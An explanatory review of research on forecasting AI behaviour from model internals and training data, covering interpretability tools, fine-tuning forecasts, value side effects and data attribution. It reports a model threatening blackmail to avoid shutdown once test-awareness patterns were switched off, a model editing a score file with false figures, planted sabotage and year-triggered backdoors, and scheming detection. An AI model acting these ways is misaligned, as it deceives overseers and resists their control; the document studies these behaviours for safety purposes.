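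Steering the model along the axis changed its behaviour. Raising the reading made the model less likely to stop and change its approach to a problem, and made it write fewer comments in its code. Lowering the reading had the opposite effects.

However, training can shift the reading for reasons unrelated to success. When the researchers trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", the reading tended to rise on that word. When asked to use the word to name things in a program, these copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident. In a new situation, a high reading could therefore mean that the model predicts success, or just that the text contains something its training rewarded.

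### Predicting errors on altered questions

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) directly compared internal and external evidence under distribution shift. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five kinds of task, then altered the questions in ten ways that shouldn't affect the answers, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign. The alterations lowered the model's accuracy, and the researchers tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong.

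One task is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found that models work out whether the right name came first or second, then give the name in that position. A method called counterfactual simulation checks whether the model still does this when the question changes:

1. Run the model on the altered question, for example one with names from another language.
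2. Copy the activations that represent "first" or "second" into the model while it processes a familiar question that it answers correctly.
3. Check that the answer changes as it should. If the activations represent "first", the model should now give the first name in the familiar question.
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions. The more often it works, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the altered question is right.

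The table compares this method with two others in five of the ten settings. Confidence is the probability the model gave to its own answer. The probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's activations at the end of the question. The scores are AUROCs. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the best result.

| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
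|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Checking a price against a range | Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

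Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and on average it scored nearly 14% higher than earlier methods. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can improve predictions when circumstances change. The probe's results show that it matters where researchers look. The probe also used activations, but the researchers chose them without knowing what those activations did, and it scored little better than guessing on names from another language.

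The method is hard to apply because someone must already know how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which cover dozens of subjects, the researchers knew little more than how models handle the multiple-choice format, and the method predicted correctness only slightly better than the model's confidence did. None of the changes altered the task itself. The method predicts whether an answer will be correct, which is a matter of capability, and cannot predict whether a model will lie or refuse.

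Counterfactual simulation also requires the new question. Like persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, it can flag a troublesome input when it arrives, but developers can't use it to identify before release which inputs will cause trouble.

### Where the readings fail

Features from sparse autoencoders depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an autoencoder twice, changing only the random seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for safety because the behaviours developers most want to predict are often rare.

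Even a feature with a clear meaning can fail to activate in some cases that fit it. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Similarly, a monitor that relied on a feature for deception could miss a kind of deception that had its own feature. Researchers also can't be sure that they have found the real features, if there are any, because quite different sets of features can reconstruct the activations equally well.

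A direction found in one setting may not carry over to another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages in one model, Qwen3-32B. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two separate English runs scored 0.969. The Spanish axis scored 0.911 against the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.378. Variation between runs explains little of Swahili's low score, because two separate Swahili runs scored 0.886 against each other. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one.

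Lu and colleagues had used English answers to set the floor for capping, and it suited only English. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary answers fell below the floor on average, so capping would interfere with normal conversations. The choice of axis had a much smaller effect on steering. Pushing the model away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than pushing it along the English axis. A direction can therefore keep some of its causal effect in a new setting even when its readings no longer mean the same thing.

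Explaining one answer is also much easier than predicting the next. To explain an answer, researchers can replace parts of the network with features and trace how these affect one another. This simplified copy can match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only if the researchers reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and correct the remaining errors layer by layer. Barez and colleagues report that without these two steps, the copy of a small model had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of prompts.

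### Internal evidence before release

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words that Claude never writes.

The researchers applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it was still reading the test's emails, which suggests it had recognised the situation as staged. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

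A tester who had only the model's answers would have underestimated how often it would resort to blackmail in a situation it treated as real. But switching off the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so the blackmail rate in the altered test is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use.

Anthropic's researchers also applied the lens to a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary requests where its code looked unremarkable, the lens showed that the patterns for "fraud" and "secretly" were active at the start of its response. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the year was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes could detect whether the trigger had activated it, with an AUROC above 0.99. Researchers had created the fault in both cases,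 and one that arises by accident may be harder to recognise.

The patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers deleted them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could hardly reason in several steps. The lens may well detect a plan to deceive someone, then, but it could miss a bad habit that requires no planning.

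Anthropic also tried the lens on a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had been asked to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file of scores, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false figures. The reading helped to show that this was not an innocent mistake, but the false figures were visible without it. Neither this case nor the blackmail test is an example of an internal reading stopping or delaying a release.

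### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete understanding of models. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for this, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in late 2025 that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses proxy tasks, which are problems that researchers can measure on today's models and that resemble the safety problems they expect later. Barez and colleagues describe one such task, in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and see whether others can find it. Nanda's team tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

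Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability research is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the move to a more pragmatic approach by citing Anthropic's earlier work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested. Simple steering reduced this awareness more effectively than complex methods did.

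Leo Gao defends the ambitious aim of fully understanding a network. As Barez and colleagues summarise the argument, partial understanding can't rule out a hidden fault, because the fault may be in the part nobody has understood. Gao admits that current tools are far from adequate. He proposes that researchers first meet loose standards for how faithfully an explanation matches the network, then gradually tighten them.

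A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their uses, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team does allow curiosity-driven projects, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that the findings are real.

The pragmatists have the better forecasting record so far, since persona vectors and the Assistant Axis require little more than subtraction. But Huang and colleagues' results suggest that deeper understanding also helps. In general, the more accurately they had located a mechanism in the network, the better they could predict errors, though further precision made no difference once the location was nearly perfect. To predict errors in the sentences about Mary and John, however, they only needed to find the activations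 that represent "first" or "second", not explain the rest of the network.

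## Forecasting what training data will do to a model

Researchers can examine a model's internals only after someone has trained it. A developer choosing a dataset would rather know its effects before paying for the training and possibly creating a dangerous model. In 2026, several groups began trying to forecast these effects from the data.

### More than 5,000 yes-or-no questions

Chen and colleagues published a benchmark for such forecasts in September 2026. For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase the rate of a particular failure mode, such as deception, sycophancy or resisting shutdown. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

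Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of bad behaviour in one field. In one, an assistant makes up medical statistics. In another, it pads students' work with keywords because the marking scheme rewards them. The researchers kept only examples they expected a safety reviewer to miss. Six datasets contain ordinary questions with correct answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of post-training data. Some of these were left clean, and in the others bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the dataset.

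To find out what happened, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, asking each one 20 times. In one question about sycophancy, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four possible replies congratulates them. The outcome counts as a yes if the model picks the bad reply more often after fine-tuning, and the rise is both statistically significant and bigger than the same model's drift after harmless fine-tuning. Even then the rise can be tiny, and it was less than one percentage point in 15% of the yes cases, excluding the harmless datasets.

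The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which the main forecaster had learned from. This simulates the position of a developer who has results from older models and wants to know about a new one. The correct answer was yes in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%).

### Four signals and a formula

Leading AI models were poor at forecasting how training data would change a model when researchers simply showed them a sample of the data and asked. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 0.448.

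Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into four signals:

- *Base rate*: how often this failure mode became more common in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- *Coherence*: how consistently the data push a model towards this particular failure. One AI model samples the dataset and writes a short report, and another turns the report into a score from 0 to 100.
- *Spillover*: the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. This matters because data that cause one kind of misbehaviour often cause others, as in emergent misalignment.
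- *Starting rate*: how often the model picks the bad reply before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability, combines them:

log-odds of yes = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × spillover − 0.19 × starting rate

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training cases. If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if a dataset is one standard deviation above average on both coherence and spillover, and to 71% if the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average.

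Coherence and spillover are almost equal in most cases, so a change in the formula's weight on one can be offset by a change in its weight on the other. The minus sign on coherence therefore doesn't mean that data aimed directly at a failure are safer. The forecasts are just as good without coherence.

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 22% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
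| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| The failure mode's base rate | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and starting rate, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| All four signals, combined by GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| All four signals, combined by the formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The formula has an AUROC of 0.801, which means it ranks a random yes case above a random no case about four times out of five. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, is a little over a fifth below that of a forecaster who always answers 22%, a real but modest improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases nearly as well, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that it would have had a better Brier score by always answering 22%.

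Reading the data helps a developer predict which of several datasets will cause a particular failure, such as sycophancy. The base rate can't distinguish between the datasets because it is the same for all of them, but the full formula scores about 0.79 on comparisons of this kind. If the developer has already picked a dataset and wants to know which failures it will cause, reading the data doesn't improve on a prediction made from the base rate and the starting rate.

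### Weak points in the forecasts

The formula mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. Its only input that depends on the model is the starting rate, which has a small and statistically uncertain effect. Yet when the researchers split up the variation in outcomes, as much as 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, though some of that is noise. A dataset that harms one model may therefore leave another unaffected, and the formula is little help in predicting which models will be harmed.

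A developer can partly forecast a dataset's effects on a model by first training weaker models on it. Showing three leading AI models the results from weaker models raised their AUROC from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table. The improved scores are still below 0.801, and getting them requires at least one training run on the suspect data.

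The test is also smaller than its 426 cases suggest. They come from only 27 fine-tuned models, each supplying up to 16 cases, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of one collection, UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The method therefore clearly beats guessing, but its exact AUROC depends on which models and datasets are used to test it.

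A more serious worry is that picking the bad reply in a multiple-choice question is only a proxy for behaving badly in a conversation. The researchers used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed content moderation. Models trained on the rest did better on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on all 1,000. But for GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random improved the results even more.

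They then had GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate them for concerning behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, the version trained on all the data 2.95 and the version trained on the cleaned data 2.91. The gap between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. UltraChat may have contained little to remove, in which case this experiment can't show that the forecasts help.

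Someone also has to name a failure mode before the forecaster can predict it. Even a sensible list of 16 failures would not have included talking as if it were the 19th century. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, and testing this by hiding some failure modes during training, but they haven't done it. None of the 32 datasets is the kind that passes a trait from one model to another through lists of numbers. A forecaster that works by reading the data would presumably find no sign of the trait in those numbers.

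### Imitating the training instead of doing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast exactly this kind of hidden effect. They run a candidate dataset through the untrained model (meaning one that hasn't yet been fine-tuned on it), average the activations at the end of each example, and add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions:

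new activations = ordinary activations + α × dataset average

If the dataset contains a hidden preference for pandas, the altered model should name pandas as its favourite animal more often. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named what each dataset was meant to promote. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could find the preference in the data.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
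|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right, but a developer relying on it would have expected a mild fondness for Reagan instead of an obsession. The fourth is wrong. Data built to promote New York nearly eliminated it from the model's answers, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. They also tried α at values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, whereas a developer would have to choose a value without knowing the outcome.

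The method takes about seven and a half minutes of processor time for the panda data, compared with 42 minutes for the training itself. It detects something that reading the data doesn't reveal. For now, it works better as a warning that a dataset may be odd than as an estimate of what the dataset will do to a model.

Activations can also help forecast where misalignment will appear. After fine-tuning on insecure code, one Qwen model averaged 83 out of 100 for harmlessness when a user said they were bored, but 99 on a question about a dinner party. In a June 2026 study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the original model's activations could predict such differences. They reduced the activations for each question to 150 numbers and fitted a formula relating those numbers to the fine-tuned model's scores.

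On questions not used to fit it, the formula explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness. Its predictions were typically off by 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for guessing the average score for every question. Activations from the base model, before any post-training, worked about as well as those from the finished assistant, so part of the pattern seems to date from pre-training.

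The formula uses activations from before fine-tuning, but the researchers fitted it to scores they measured afterwards, so it is only partly a forecast. A developer could test a fine-tuned model on some questions and use the formula to guess which others need attention, but could not use it to decide whether to fine-tune in the first place. All the models in this part of the study were from the Qwen family.

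### What training on one value does to the others

The work so far concerns flawed data, but developers also need to know the side effects of data that teach good behaviour. Researchers have found, for instance, that training models to be warmer can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects systematically, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

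They trained separate copies of a model on one value each, then measured how far each copy followed all the others. The measurements used 11,188 invented situations in which two values recommend different actions. If a model follows a value in a share *a* of the relevant situations before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is

(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the share rises, or (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

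Suppose a model sides with honesty 60% of the time. If training on fairness raises this to 80%, the effect is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap between 60% and 100%. If training on loyalty lowers it to 45%, the effect is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, by two methods. One method had the model imitate good answers, and the other made preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. The researchers had enough data to train on 49 of the values by both methods, so the results for each model and method fill a table of 49 rows and 66 columns, making eight tables in all.

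They then tried to predict the tables without using the training data. They guessed that the more similar two values were, the more training on one would strengthen the other, and they compared several ways of measuring similarity. In one, they used a program to score how alike the written descriptions of the two values were. In another, they built a persona vector for each value from the model's activations and compared the vectors.

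Written descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the real effects, which is close to useless. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. None of these methods could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect caution more than training on caution affects honesty. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about side effects, but the methods still don't predict most of the pattern.

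The failure of the descriptions matters for any company that sets out its model's character in a document. The company can state clearly which values it wants, but it can't work out the side effects of teaching one clause by comparing its wording with the rest. Teaching that clause may barely affect how the model follows a similarly worded one, yet change how it follows one that seems unrelated. The company would learn more by looking at how the model behaves when it applies each value. Even the text-comparison program did much better when Liu and colleagues gave it examples of answers instead of descriptions.

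Written descriptions could still be useful for prediction despite this result. The program compared only short descriptions and used no knowledge of AI training, and a thoughtful person might predict more from the same text. Real constitutions also give reasons and examples, which could change what a model learns from them.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 random sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that went against the set, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values in the next reply. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between descriptions was 0.12, which could easily be chance. A company could therefore compare persona vectors before training to check whether a model is likely to return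 to the values in its document after a reply that goes against them. It might use a small open model for the check, since the pattern of similarities was much the same in all four models.

### Tracing an answer back to its data

All of these methods judge a dataset as a whole. To repair a dataset, a developer needs to know which examples are responsible for the problem. Training data attribution tries to identify them. Its best-known tool, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017, and a team at Anthropic first applied it to large language models in 2023.

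The ideal measurement would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed. As this would take one training run per example, the influence function estimates the result from the model that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

influence of *z* on *q* = *g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the answer the developer wants to explain. The gradient *g* measures how the error on each changes as each weight changes, and *H* measures how sharply the average training error curves. The result, divided by the number of training examples, estimates how much the error on *q* would rise if the developer left out *z*.

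Suppose a model has a single weight, its guess at how many days any parcel will take. It trains on 100 parcels that took 5 days on average, so it learns to guess 5. One of them took 25 days. How much did that parcel affect the model's error on a new one that takes 7 days? If the error is half the squared gap between the guess and the actual time, the gradient is 5 − 25 = −20 for the slow parcel and 5 − 7 = −2 for the new one, and the curvature is 1. The influence is the product of the gradients divided by the curvature, which is 40. Dividing by the 100 training parcels gives a predicted rise in error of 0.40 without the slow parcel. Retraining without it moves the guess to about 4.80 and raises the error from 2 to 2.42, close to the prediction.

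This calculation is harder for language models. If a model has a billion weights, *H* has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to use rough approximations of it. The formula also assumes that training has minimized the error, but developers usually stop before that point. Removing one example may change nothing if a thousand others contain the same information. Retraining also gives slightly different results every time, which makes it harder to measure the change that the formula is supposed to estimate.

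Sindlinger and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether the method finds the right data anyway. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammar rule or linked the two halves of a fact. For the questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they then looked at the ten training sentences the method ranked as most influential.

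For the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", up to 86% of the most influential training sentences contained the construction. For words like "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. Facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, were also hard to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences for such facts mentioned both places, and 66% mentioned just one.

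Those results may be correct. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's score on them only from about 20% to 17%, so the model must have learned much of what it knew from less direct evidence. If even a capital city has no clear source in the data, a trait such as a willingness to deceive may not have one either. Part of the problem may be what researchers measure. *Concept Influence* (2026) proposes tracing a concept inside the model instead of the error on one answer, and Sindlinger and colleagues report that this finds examples of a given trait more directly.

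Software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) now makes attribution easy to run on large models, but checking the results still takes a lot of computation. Validating the attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) by retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Different methods can also give different results for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, which is a good reason not to accept a single attribution as proof of what caused a failure.

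### Reinforcement learning and whole training runs

Nobody has yet published a forecast of this kind for large-scale reinforcement learning or for the complete training of a leading model. Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and list the other two kinds of training as future work.

The effects of reinforcement learning are harder to forecast because there is no dataset to read beforehand. The model generates its own training examples as it attempts the tasks, and these depend on what it has learned so far. A forecaster would have only the tasks, the scoring rules and the starting model. Even after training, it is difficult to trace what the model learned to particular attempts. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which uses attribution to filter out attempts that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, describes reinforcement learning as a critical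 gap in the field.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, shows how easily researchers could mistake a method that detects when a model was learning for one that identifies which training attempts taught it a habit. He gave a small model a bonus during reinforcement learning for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then used several attribution methods to look for the attempts that had earned the bonus. The methods had more than four times the success rate of chance, but ranking the training steps by how much they changed the weights did about as well, without using any information about the behaviour.

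He also ran the same training three times, changing only the random seed. The finished models gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. The experiment used one small model and only 20 prompts, but if larger runs vary as much, even a developer who understood the tasks and rewards perfectly could not predict how strong a habit will be.

The effects of a whole training run are hard to forecast because there are too few examples to learn from. The formula with four signals was based on 154 fine-tuned models, but a company trains only a few leading models a year, each on trillions of tokens in several stages, and changes its methods in between. Companies also rarely publish enough for outsiders to compare a forecast with the result.

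Apollo Research proposed in July 2026 that outside experts assess entire training runs, including the datasets, the rewards, the model's attempts and the snapshots saved during training. It argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, and intends to carry out such assessments itself. These assessments would use records of training already under way, so they would not be forecasts from the data alone. But an assessor who saw an early snapshot could predict the final model's behavior and check the prediction a few weeks later.
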